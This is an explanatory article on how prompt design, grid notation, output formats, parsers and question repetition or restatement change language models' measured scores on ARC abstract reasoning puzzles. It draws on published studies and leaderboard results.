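# Step-by-step prompts and fixed output formats in testing language models on abstract reasoning puzzles

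## Abstract pattern puzzles and the prompts that present them

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of grid puzzles that the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019 to test general intelligence in people and machines. Each puzzle has a few solved examples, in which the same unstated rule turns one coloured grid into another, and a new grid to which the solver must apply that rule. AI companies now routinely quote ARC scores when they release language models.

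To test a language model on such a puzzle, testers usually write the grids out as text, add instructions to form a prompt, and run a program that extracts the answer from the reply. They often also instruct the model to reason in numbered steps, restate the problem first, or reply in JSON, a strict notation for structured data. These instructions can raise or lower the score on the same puzzle. To read an ARC score as a measure of ability, one has to know how much of it came from the wording and format of the test.

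### A small puzzle, as a model receives it

Here is an invented puzzle in the ARC style, much smaller than most real ones:

```
{"train": [
   {"input":  [[1, 0, 0], [1, 1, 0], [0, 0, 0]],
    "output": [[0, 0, 1], [0, 1, 1], [0, 0, 0]]},
   {"input":  [[0, 0, 2], [0, 2, 2], [0, 0, 2]],
    "output": [[2, 0, 0], [2, 2, 0], [2, 0, 0]]}],
 "test": [
   {"input":  [[3, 0, 0], [3, 0, 0], [3, 3, 0]],
    "output":
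```

Each digit stands for a colour, and each inner pair of brackets encloses one row. The pairs under "train" are the solved examples, called demonstrations. The text stops where the answer should begin. The rule is to mirror the grid from left to right by reversing every row, so the correct answer is [[0, 0, 3], [0, 0, 3], [0, 3, 3]]. On a screen, a person would see a coloured L turn into a J.

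Other rules fit the demonstrations too. "Mirror the grid if it contains a 1 or a 2, otherwise copy it" agrees with both pairs but gives a different answer for the test grid. Puzzle designers exclude such rules by assuming a preference for simplicity. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that ARC builds on "core knowledge" such as objects, number and elementary geometry, and that solvers should prefer a simple combination of these notions that fits over a more complex one.

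Real puzzles typically have two to five demonstrations and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in up to ten colours, according to the technical paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). They are hard to read in this notation. The blog post *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024) prints a real task with a test grid of ten rows and nine columns, and its author doubts that most people could solve it from the text. People who take the test see coloured squares instead.

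### The benchmarks and their scoring

The original 2019 collection is now called ARC-AGI-1. Chollet made its 1,000 puzzles by hand: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation, and two unpublished sets of 100. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, runs the official tests and an annual competition. For its leaderboard, the foundation tests commercial models on the "semi-private" set, which it never publishes but has to send to the companies' servers. The "private" set is used only in the competition.

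In March 2025 the foundation launched ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the format but makes the rules harder for AI. ARC Prize (2025) reported at the launch that at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. The semi-private and private sets hold 120 puzzles each, so each puzzle counts for a little under one percentage point of the score.

ConceptARC, which Moskvichev and colleagues made in 2023, uses the same grids for a narrower purpose. It has 30 puzzles for each of 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Its designers kept all 480 puzzles easy for people and based each one on a single concept, so a researcher can check whether a solver has found that concept.

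Scoring is by exact match. The solver chooses the height and width of the output grid and fills every cell, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. In the small puzzle above, a model that reverses the first two rows but leaves the third unchanged gets seven of nine cells right and scores zero.

Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, an entrant submits two outputs for each test grid and scores if either matches. (The data repository, *ARC AGI 2*, still describes three trials.) If a model solved a puzzle on 60% of tries, and its tries were independent, two attempts would raise its chance to 1 − 0.4² = 84%. The real gain is smaller because tries are not independent, and a model that fails a puzzle once will probably fail it again. Two-attempt scores are still not directly comparable with one-attempt scores, which Beger and colleagues report.

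### Current scores

The best models solve nearly all of the static puzzles. The ARC-AGI benchmark figures below come from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which runs to 20 November 2026, and the ConceptARC figures come from Beger and colleagues.

| Benchmark | What the solver does | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infers a rule from a few grid pairs | 98.5% (GPT-6.2 and several others) |
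| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Same format, harder rules | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Learns an unexplained turn-based game by playing it | 100% (GPT-6.2, with a provider adapter) |
| ConceptARC (2023) | Same format as ARC-AGI-1, one simple concept per puzzle | 77.1% (o3, one attempt); people 73.0% |

OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times the computation. Scores started low again on ARC-AGI-2. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored below 3%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Nineteen months later, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%.

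Systems that run offline on modest hardware have followed. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Another entrant, Frieder (2026), describes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* a system that reached 87.22 on the public leaderboard with an open-source model and four graphics processors. Several agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and another agent revises their answers. Frieder credits the result to many design, inference and training choices together, so the score reflects the whole system and not only its language model.

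ARC-AGI-3 shows the same effect more clearly. ARC Prize runs it with two harnesses, the software that passes text between the test and the model. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the provider adapter also preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter at its highest reasoning setting, and 38.6% and 98.4% at medium effort, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, and that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. ARC-AGI-3 uses games, not grid puzzles, but these gaps of about 30 to 60 points between harnesses appear without any change to the model.

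High scores make prompt experiments harder to run. Ten entries in ARC Prize's table tie at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which looks like a ceiling. On ARC-AGI-2, a change of wording can lower the score of a model at 95.8% but can't raise it by more than about four points. Smaller models' scores have room to rise or fall. Inkling 2 Mini, from Thinking Machines, scores 49.3% on ARC-AGI-2, and Reflection's Beam 1.0 scores 23.5%.

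### The parts of a prompt

ARC Prize published the short prompt it gave to o3 along with the December 2024 results. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as very simple in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024). ARC Prize has used it for every ARC-AGI-1 evaluation since, according to Beger and colleagues, who based their own prompts on it. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, the model receives the task and returns an answer grid, without code execution or web search unless the published settings list them, and is scored on a single run. A fixed prompt gives all models the same instructions, but it doesn't show how much any model's score would change with a different prompt.

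The *arc agi 2* prompt in EvalScope, a third-party test tool, is similarly plain. Its system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the puzzle, is two sentences long. The first assigns a role ("You are an expert at abstract reasoning and pattern recognition"), and the second tells the model to "figure out the transformation rule and apply it to a new test input". Neither mentions numbered steps or a restatement.

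Experimenters often add more. A prompt with all the common ingredients, for the small puzzle above, might read:

```
Each pair below shows a grid before and after the same change.
[the puzzle]
Restate the puzzle in your own words.
Then reason step by step. Step 1: describe each grid.
Step 2: state the rule. Step 3: apply it to the test input.
End with one JSON object with two fields, "rule" and "output".
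Write no more than 300 words.
```

Encoding a puzzle's colours as digits can suggest rules that the colours themselves would not. Testers notice this part of the prompt least, because the digits look like a neutral copy of the colours. When Beger and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a puzzle in which the solver should remove the top and bottom objects, the model produced a rule that sorted shapes by size and then by the numerical value of their colour. A person who saw only the colours could not have come up with that rule, because it depends on the digits.

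Prompts differ in how much they direct the model's reasoning. In direct answering, the model writes the grid at once. Step-by-step prompting, also called chain-of-thought prompting, tells the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. The sample prompt goes further and sets out the stages in advance (prescribed steps), which also imposes the tester's idea of how to solve the puzzle. The separate instruction to restate may help the model organise the grids, or it may introduce a copying error that spoils everything after it.

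The line about JSON requests a format, which the model may fail to follow. Some testers instead enforce the format with software that blocks any non-conforming text while the model writes. Beger and colleagues requested a JSON object containing both the rule and the output grid. The "rule" field makes the answer longer, but it gives the researcher a statement to compare with the grid. It is part of the answer, separate from the reasoning that comes before it.

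Length limits can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to the puzzles' difficulty. A cap of 300 words is harmless for a grid of nine cells, but a 30-by-30 grid has 900 numbers, so the model would have to break the limit or leave the grid unfinished. ARC Prize sets a limit for each model in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Models can also run out of time. In ARC Prize's April 2025 tests, o3 at medium effort returned answers to 93 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong and published a score of 53%. Among the returned answers, about 57% were correct. At high effort, o3 returned only 37 answers, of which 82% were correct. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have given a score of about 30%. ARC Prize left that run off the leaderboard because too few answers came back, and noted that answers returned early were more often correct,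 so the 37 were not a fair sample.

A program called a parser then extracts the grid from the reply, and the prompt has to ask for a format the parser can read. If the model writes a friendly sentence before the correct J-shaped grid, a parser that treats the whole reply as JSON will reject the reply, but one that searches for the last bracketed grid will accept it. Beger and colleagues counted a grid as correct only if it matched the solution exactly and was in the requested format. Most wrong answers in their tests were properly formed grids with the wrong contents. A small share, mostly in the tests with images, had rows of uneven length or entries that were not whole numbers.

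### Ordinary models and reasoning models

An instruction to think step by step affects ordinary language models and reasoning models differently. An ordinary language model starts its answer immediately unless the prompt says otherwise, so the instruction adds a stage of working. A reasoning model's developer has trained it to produce a long chain of thought before its visible answer, even without the instruction. According to Mitchell, OpenAI's o1 and o3 write a description of a step towards the solution, then use that text to guide the next step. Telling such a model to reason may add nothing, or may add a second, shorter round of reasoning to the trained one.

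In the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, ARC Prize distinguishes "Base LLMs", which answer the grid puzzles in a single shot without extended reasoning, from "Reasoning Systems", which it plots at several reasoning levels. The reasoning level is set outside the prompt and can change a score a lot. The released o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium. On ConceptARC, Beger and colleagues also tested three non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o, and all three scored much lower than the reasoning models.

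The jump from GPT-4o's 5% to o3-preview's 75.7%, the usual evidence for the power of trained reasoning, overstates its effect. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. The preview also drew several samples for each puzzle, six in the cheaper run and 1,024 in the expensive one, and Mitchell's understanding is that it then returned the most frequent answer. The released o3, which was not trained directly on the puzzles, still beat GPT-4o by a wide margin. Reasoning clearly helps, but the two scores don't show by how much.

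### Performance, competence and three places to lose a point

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, the behaviour that a test records, from competence, the general ability behind it. Beger and colleagues cite Firestone (2020) among those who have urged AI researchers to make this distinction, and they note that in most AI studies researchers report accuracy and assume that it reflects ability. Their own results show that accuracy can overstate or understate ability. With text grids, models reached high accuracy while often relying on rules less abstract than the designers intended. When the same puzzles were presented as images, o3's accuracy at medium effort fell from 77.1% to 5.6%, yet a substantial share of the rules that models wrote for the images still captured the intended idea.

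Prompts and formats can separate performance from competence in a more mundane way. A model may understand the mirror rule, slip on one row, and score zero. Another may produce a perfect grid that the parser cannot read. For one attempt at a puzzle, a simple product keeps these failures apart:

measured score = P(rule found) × P(rule applied correctly, given that the model found it) × P(answer accepted by the parser, given that it is correct)

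Suppose a model finds the rule in 80% of puzzles and applies it correctly in 90% of those, and the parser accepts 85% of its correct answers. Its measured score is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.61. If the parser accepted every correct answer, the score would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The 11-point difference comes from puzzles the model solved but the test marked wrong.

Two models can get the same score for different reasons. If one model finds the rule in 80% of puzzles, applies it correctly 90% of the time, and loses 15% of its correct answers to the parser, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.61. A model that finds the rule in only 68% of puzzles, applies it equally well, and loses no answers to the parser also scores 0.68 × 0.9 = 0.61. The second model is the weaker reasoner, but a leaderboard would rank the two equally. Repairing the parser would raise the first model's score to 0.72 and leave the second's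 unchanged.

A prompt can change any of the three factors, and it can raise one while lowering another. For example, an instruction to reason in steps might raise the share of rules found from 0.80 to 0.88 but lower the accepted share from 0.85 to 0.77, because the longer replies run into the length limit more often. The new score would be 0.88 × 0.9 × 0.77 = 0.61, about the same as before, so an experimenter who looked only at the total would conclude that the instruction had no effect.

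The middle factor covers only the puzzles whose rule the model has found. A better prompt may help the model find the rules of harder puzzles with larger grids, where slips are more common. The middle factor then falls even if the model applies each rule as well as before. The product also leaves out correct answers that a model reaches by a wrong rule, which raise the measured score without raising the first factor.

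## Restating the puzzle: grid encodings, changed symbols and repeated questions

A grid has no natural form as text, so the tester has to choose what stands for a colour, what separates two cells and what marks the end of a row. The puzzle is the same whatever the tester chooses, but a language model's score can depend on the choice. The tester can also print the puzzle twice, or tell the model to repeat or rephrase it before solving it.

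### The grid as text

Here is the test grid of the small mirror puzzle in five notations:

```
Nested list:            [[3, 0, 0], [3, 0, 0], [3, 3, 0]]
Comma-separated rows:   3,0,0
                        3,0,0
                        3,3,0
Coordinates:            (0,0)=3 (1,0)=3 (2,0)=3 (2,1)=3
Mask for colour 3:      100 / 100 / 110
Symbols:                @!! / @!! / @@!
```

All five encodings carry the same information, except that the coordinates leave out the size of the grid, but they leave different amounts of work to the model. In the coordinate list, touching cells can be far apart, so the model has to work out from the numbers that they touch. Masks need a separate grid for every colour. In rows without separators, some tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens) join up to three digits into one token, so the row "300" may reach the model as a single unit instead of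 three cells.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a comparison of nine grid notations. Johan Land, an independent researcher, compared them while building a solver that combines several commercial models and led the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in February 2026 with 72.9%. Comma-separated rows performed best, ahead of space-separated rows, semicolons, XML tags, Python lists, coordinates, symbols, binary masks and a compact format with vertical bars. A poor choice lowered performance by around 10% compared with comma-separated rows. Compact notations that models find hard to write, such as coordinates and masks, did substantially worse than that, so brevity alone is evidently not enough. The choice mattered more as grids grew, because the notation then takes up a larger share of the tokens available for reasoning.

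The 10% is a rough figure. Land gives no scores for the individual notations and made the comparison during development, on earlier model versions than the final solver uses. Land lists a controlled repeat among the experiments not done, because a full run of the system cost about $2,400. The result is a good reason for testers to report their encoding, but it doesn't show how much worse a current model would do with a different one.

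An earlier approach described objects instead of cells. In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023), Yudong Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 fifty of the most straightforward ARC puzzles as text, and it solved 13. When they used a separate program to turn each grid into a list of its objects, the number of solved puzzles nearly doubled. Those scores are now only of historical interest, but the experiment raises the question of how much of a puzzle any helpful restatement solves in advance. A program that lists the objects has already grouped the cells that belong together, which is a good part of the problem in many ARC puzzles, so some of the gain comes from the program and not from GPT-4.

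### Distance between cells, and enlarged puzzles

Writing a grid as text turns its two dimensions into one sequence. In a grid 30 cells wide, with a separator after each digit, a cell's right-hand neighbour is two tokens away but the cell below it is about 60 tokens away. A horizontal line becomes a run of equal digits, while a vertical line of the same length becomes single digits spread through the text.

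Mikel Bober-Irizar, writing as anokas, examined the consequences in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (December 2024). He had earlier let LLaMA and GPT-4 attempt puzzles both row by row and column by column, which improved their performance by up to a factor of two. The mirror puzzle shows why the order can matter. Row by row, the model has to reverse the digits inside each row. Column by column, the test grid is [3,3,3], [0,0,3], [0,0,0], and the answer is the same three lists in reverse order. Part of the gain may have come from the extra attempt, and he expected the gain to shrink for models with built-in reasoning.

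The blog post also sorts puzzles by the total number of cells in their demonstrations. Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles and struggled above 512 cells, while the o3 preview could handle up to perhaps 4,096 cells. Most of the puzzles cluster around 1,024 cells, so a model that learned to handle somewhat larger grids would suddenly be able to attempt most of the benchmark. On this reading, ARC understated earlier models' reasoning and overstated o3's advance. In a study with about ten online participants per puzzle, people's success rates did not depend on size in this way.

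Larger puzzles might be harder in other ways. To keep the rule constant, anokas took 39 puzzles that o1-mini had solved on the first try and duplicated every row and column, so that each cell became a two-by-two block. A person would find the enlarged puzzles about as easy as the originals, but o1-mini solved only 8 of them.

Some of that drop would have happened even if the puzzles had not been enlarged. When o1-mini was re-tested on 57 puzzles that ARC Prize had recorded it as solving, it solved only 39 (68%). At the same rate, it would have solved about 27 of those 39 on another run. The fall from about 27 to 8 is still large, although re-running the originals alongside the enlarged puzzles would have been a better control.

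The experiment doesn't show whether o1-mini missed the pattern in the larger grids or found it and made mistakes while writing the answer. Such mistakes alone could produce a drop of this size. Suppose o1-mini understood all the puzzles and failed only through independent errors in single cells. Its chance of completing a puzzle without an error would then be 68%. An enlarged puzzle has four times as many cells, so the chance falls to 0.68⁴ = 21%, or 8 puzzles out of 39. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation treats all puzzles alike. But the calculation shows that a model could lose most of its score to enlargement without understanding the rules any less.

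The best current models score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and no longer have much trouble with grids of the benchmark's normal size. That score doesn't measure how well they would do on enlarged puzzles, many of which would exceed the usual limit of 30 by 30 cells.

### Replacing the digits with symbols

Replacing a puzzle's digits with other symbols is a more direct test of whether a model depends on the familiar notation than enlarging the puzzle, because it leaves the layout unchanged. Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 this way on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They replaced 0 with an exclamation mark, 1 with a question mark, 3 with @, and so on up to 9, and kept the same prompt and medium reasoning effort. They ran each version twice.

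| Puzzles | Run | Digits | Symbols | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | First | 77.2% | 63.2% | 14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Second | 80.8% | 67.1% | 13.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | First | 22.5% | 16.8% | 5.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Second | 23.5% | 13.5% | 10.0 |

Scores varied by up to four points when the same test was repeated. The losses on ARC-AGI-1 are much larger than this noise, as even the worse run with digits beat the better run with symbols by ten points. The loss on ARC-AGI-2 is smaller in points but larger as a proportion. Averaged over both runs, GPT-5.2 lost about a third of its ARC-AGI-2 score and a little under a fifth of its ARC-AGI-1 score.

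Beger and colleagues conclude that models such as GPT-5.2 have overfitted to the digit notation through training on ARC puzzles, and that scores with digits overestimate their more general ability. Digits can inflate scores by allowing numerical shortcuts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, sorted shapes partly by the value of their colour digits. In an "above and below" puzzle, o3 relied on the largest colour number, because the colour that was out of place happened to have the higher number in both demonstrations. If @ and # replace 3 and 4, neither colour has a larger number, so a model has to find another rule.

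The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and other explanations are possible. Characters such as &, # and % have special uses in programming languages and markup, and models have seen far fewer tables of them than tables of digits. A model might therefore read the symbol grids less accurately without having memorised anything about ARC. A third version of the puzzles, which kept the digits but shuffled which colour each one stood for, could help distinguish these explanations. The notation would be as familiar as before, but any learned habit tied to particular digits, such as treating 0 as the background, would fail. A large drop in performance would suggest overfitting, and a small one would suggest trouble reading unusual characters.

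Some benchmarks now include such a substitution in their scoring. *A2RBench* (2026), which generates abstract reasoning tasks automatically, reports each model's accuracy on symbolic tasks minus its accuracy after the symbols are remapped, and treats the difference as a proxy for an "illusion of understanding". The objection about unfamiliar characters applies here too, unless the new symbols are as common in training text as the old ones.

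### The dispute over altered alphabets

Psychologists and computer scientists had already argued over the effect of changed symbols in letter-string analogies. In a typical problem, "a b c" becomes "a b d", and the solver has to change "i j k" in the same way. The answer is "i j l", because the rule replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. As Beger and colleagues recount, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 reached human-level accuracy on such problems. Hodel and West (2023) and Lewis and Mitchell (2025) then found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on variations that did not affect people's performance.

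The critics' main variation was an altered alphabet. For example, if the alphabet given in the prompt begins "k d r a m t", then "k d r" becomes "k d a", and the same change turns "d r a" into "d r m". The rule is the same as before, but the familiar order of the letters no longer helps. The critics argued that a model that solves the ordinary problem but fails this one probably relied on strings like those in its training data.

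Webb and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, that the altered problems also require the solver to count positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which language models do badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. A version of GPT-4 that could count by writing and running code solved the altered problems about as well as people did. Lewis and Mitchell had checked whether the models could name the letter before or after a given one in a shuffled alphabet, and the models mostly could.

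The two sides disagree more about what the test should measure than about the scores. If analogical reasoning includes using a new ordering on the spot, a model that needs a program to do so has a gap in that ability. If the ordering is only material to reason about, the program removes an obstacle that the test was not meant to measure.

This reply has less force against the ARC result. The letter problems depend on alphabetical order, so a shuffled alphabet gives the solver a new order to learn. The colours in an ARC puzzle have no order, so a solver who sees @ in place of 3 has nothing extra to learn or count. The reply's general warning still applies to both cases. A lower score on altered material shows that the alteration made the test harder, but a further experiment would have to show which part of the task became harder.

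### Printing the question twice

The tester can also repeat the puzzle unchanged in the prompt. This might help because most language models process text from left to right, so what a model computes at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. When it processes the first demonstration, it can't yet use the test grid. Repeating the puzzle lets the model use the whole first copy while it processes the second.

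Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this idea on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. Their prompt gave the question, then "Read the question again:" and the question a second time. Across 14 datasets and 112 experiments, repeating the question usually helped a little. With OpenAI's older davinci-003 model and no reasoning instruction, accuracy rose on average by 3.8 points on arithmetic, 2.5 on commonsense questions and 1.9 on symbolic tasks. With an instruction to think step by step, the gains were 2.2, 1.2 and 5.3 points. Repeating the question raised ChatGPT's accuracy in 71% of its experiments, but without a reasoning instruction it lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 59.5% on a set of algebra problems. Giving the question two or three times worked best. Accuracy declined with more repetitions, possibly because the model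 treated them as an example and began repeating the question itself.

A larger effect appeared when Google researchers repeated the entire prompt. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on seven benchmarks. They ran the multiple-choice benchmarks both with the question first and with the options first, which gave 70 comparisons in total. They counted a win when one prompt was significantly better at p < 0.1 on the McNemar test, which uses only the items answered correctly under just one of the two prompts. When the models were instructed not to reason, the repeated prompt won 47 comparisons and lost none. If repetition had no effect, about seven of the 70 comparisons would pass that threshold by chance, split between wins and losses.

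The biggest gains came on two tasks that the researchers designed for the purpose. In one, the model has to give the 25th name in a list of 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.3% to 97.3%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not improve performance, so the gain came from the repeated content and not from the length.

When Leviathan and colleagues told the models to think step by step, the advantage of repeating the prompt almost disappeared, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties in 28 comparisons. Chance could produce up to about three significant results in 28, so the six wins and losses are weak evidence for any effect. The advantage probably shrank because a model's reasoning often starts by restating parts of the prompt. Leviathan and colleagues note that reasoning models often learn to do this in training, in which case the tester's second copy adds little.

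Repeating only the question seems to help less than repeating the whole prompt. *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) tested five models on 500 questions from each of three reading-comprehension datasets, printing each question one, three or five times, and found no significant effect in any setting. The largest rise was six points, for Llama-3.1 on questions without the accompanying text. Most of the prompts put the passage first and the repeated questions after it, so the model processed the passage before it reached the question. This order could explain the lack of a gain, but a prompt with the question on both sides of the passage did no better. There may also have been little room for improvement, since GPT-4o-mini already answered 99% of one dataset correctly with a single copy of the question.

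None of these three studies tested abstract grid puzzles. The ARC benchmark listed in two of them is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a collection of multiple-choice questions. The most similar task is finding the 25th name, since solving a grid puzzle also requires finding items by their position in a long list. An ordinary model that answers a grid puzzle immediately might therefore gain from a second copy of the prompt. The step-by-step results suggest little or no gain for a reasoning model, but this would need to be tested on grids.

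### Asking the model to restate the question

Instead of repeating the prompt, the tester can ask the model to restate it. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rephrase and Respond*, told GPT-4 to rephrase and expand each question and then answer it in the same reply. On ten tasks, its average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 89.8%. Four other wordings of the instruction gave averages between 87.2% and 89.0%, so the result did not depend on one particular wording.

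The gains were uneven. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 21.4% to 86.8% on joining the last letters of four names, and from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.3% on deciding whether a famous person was born on an even day. On a standard set of commonsense questions, it rose only from 84.1% to 85.5%. Deng and colleagues attribute these differences to how clear the original questions were. Asked whether Mother Teresa was born in an "even month", GPT-4 sometimes took the phrase to mean a month with an even number of days. It could answer once it had spelled out a sensible reading. GPT-3.5 and the smaller open model Vicuna gained less, and on one task they did slightly worse than before.

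This explanation gives little reason to expect the same gain on grid puzzles, which the study did not include. An ARC prompt has hardly any wording to misread. The unclear part is the rule, which a model can state correctly only after solving the puzzle. A description in words may also lose information. "A red L in the corner" omits which corner, how long the arms are and which way they point, and exact-match scoring depends on all of these.

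The rise in GPT-4's scores also combines two effects. Telling a model to rephrase the question produces clearer wording, but it also makes the model write more before answering, which can help by itself. Shaier and colleagues come closer to separating these effects. They had each model paraphrase the question, then put the paraphrases beside the original in a new prompt, so the model had the clearer wording without having to write it in its answer. This brought no significant gain, and DeepSeek-V3 fell from 73% to 69% on one dataset when given five versions of the question. They contrast their finding with that of Mekala and colleagues (2024), who reported benefits from telling models to restate the question in their response. Writing out the restatement may therefore help more than the clearer wording does, though the studies used different tasks and models.

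The closest evidence from grid puzzles comes from Land, who tried a chain of three requests, first to identify the objects, then to identify the transformation and finally to solve the puzzle. Both long and short handovers between the stages caused confusion, and Land dropped the design, along with prompts that prescribed reasoning steps. Land gives no scores for the chain, so this evidence is a developer's judgement.

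### What a copying error costs

A model that restates a puzzle by copying its grids can make copying mistakes. If it gets each cell wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of copying n cells perfectly is (1 − e)ⁿ. A 20-by-20 grid has 400 cells, so at an error rate of 0.1% per cell, the chance of a perfect copy is 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 67%. A puzzle with three demonstrations and one test input has seven grids. If each has 400 cells, the chance of copying all seven perfectly is 0.999²⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 6%.

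| Size of each grid | One grid, 0.1% errors | Seven grids, 0.1% errors | One grid, 0.01% errors | Seven grids, 0.01% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 90% | 50% | 99% | 93% |
| 20 × 20 | 67% | 6% | 96% | 76% |
| 30 × 30 | 41% | 0.2% | 91% | 53% |

These error rates are illustrations, not measurements, but some models do have trouble reproducing grids. anokas describes cases in which the o3 preview clearly had the right idea but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size. Beger and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared concepts in ConceptARC. In the "count" puzzles, where the answer is often a single short row or column, o3 at medium effort with code tools solved 80% and people 61%. In the "clean up" puzzles, where the solver must remove stray cells and reproduce everything else, o3 solved 46.7% and people 89%. The "clean up" puzzles also require telling stray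 cells from real ones, so the gap doesn't reflect copying alone.

Real errors probably also come in clusters. Suppose the model never miscopies a single cell but skips or garbles one row in a thousand. The average share of wrong cells is still about 0.1%, but a 20-by-20 grid now has only 20 chances to go wrong, so the model copies it perfectly 98% of the time. It copies all seven grids perfectly 87% of the time. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the number of spoiled puzzles unless the tester also knows how the errors are distributed.

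A model that miscopies a grid can still answer correctly, because the original grids stay in its context, the text it can draw on while it writes. In the mirror puzzle, the model might miscopy the bottom row of the test grid, [3, 3, 0], as [3, 0, 0]. If it mirrors its own copy, it writes [0, 0, 3], which is wrong, but if it mirrors the original row, it writes the correct [0, 3, 3].

The effect of an error in restating the puzzle depends on where it occurs. An error in the test grid can carry over into the answer. An error in a demonstration can make the true rule appear not to fit, so the model may abandon a correct idea, but the other demonstrations still support that rule and may lead the model to recheck the original puzzle. Many errors will also be in cells that don't matter to the rule.

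The overall loss also depends on how often the model works from its copy. Suppose it does so for a quarter of the puzzles, and an error in the copied test grid always spoils the answer. With 400 cells and a 0.1% error rate per cell, the copy contains an error 33% of the time, so restating loses 0.25 × 0.33 ≈ 8% of the answers that would otherwise have been correct. If the model always worked from its copy, it would lose 33%. It risks the same slips when writing the answer grid, whether or not it restated the puzzle.

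The protection disappears when a system passes only the restatement to a second request. With seven 20-by-20 grids and an independent 0.1% chance of error in each cell, the second model would receive an exact copy of the puzzle about 6% of the time, and it could not check the copy against the original. The two-step version of Deng and colleagues' method avoids this by passing on both the original question and the rephrased one. A tester who wants the puzzle repeated can avoid copying errors by having software print the second copy.

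## Demanding numbered or staged reasoning

Step-by-step prompting and prescribed steps both come from mathematics tests, where written steps raise scores a lot. On puzzles with an unstated rule, experiments with ordinary language models have mostly found that these methods lower scores. There is less evidence for reasoning models, and adding "think step by step" seems to have a small effect on them.

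### Why written steps help with mathematics

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If a word problem needs five calculations, each depending on the one before, a model that answers immediately has to do all five before it writes its first token. Writing out the steps spreads the work over many tokens and keeps each intermediate result in the context for the next step.

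Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022 by putting worked solutions in the prompt instead of bare answers. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 16% to 47%. Another group then found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" also improved results on many problems, without any worked solutions.

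Later work found large gains from chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting mainly on mathematics and logic. *To CoT or not to CoT?* combines an analysis of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, models scored almost the same with and without written steps unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

The hard part of an ARC puzzle is usually finding the rule, so step-by-step prompts may help less than the puzzles' resemblance to logic problems suggests. A word problem, by contrast, supplies the quantities, and the solver has to carry out the calculation. Written steps give a model more room to reverse each row of the mirror puzzle, but only after it has noticed that the grids are mirrored.

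### Sixteen models on nine kinds of pattern puzzle

In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared direct answering with step-by-step prompting on 8,594 problems from nine datasets. In each problem, the model sees a few input-output pairs that follow one rule and must give the output for a new input. The 16 models ranged from small open ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B, to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and none was a reasoning model.

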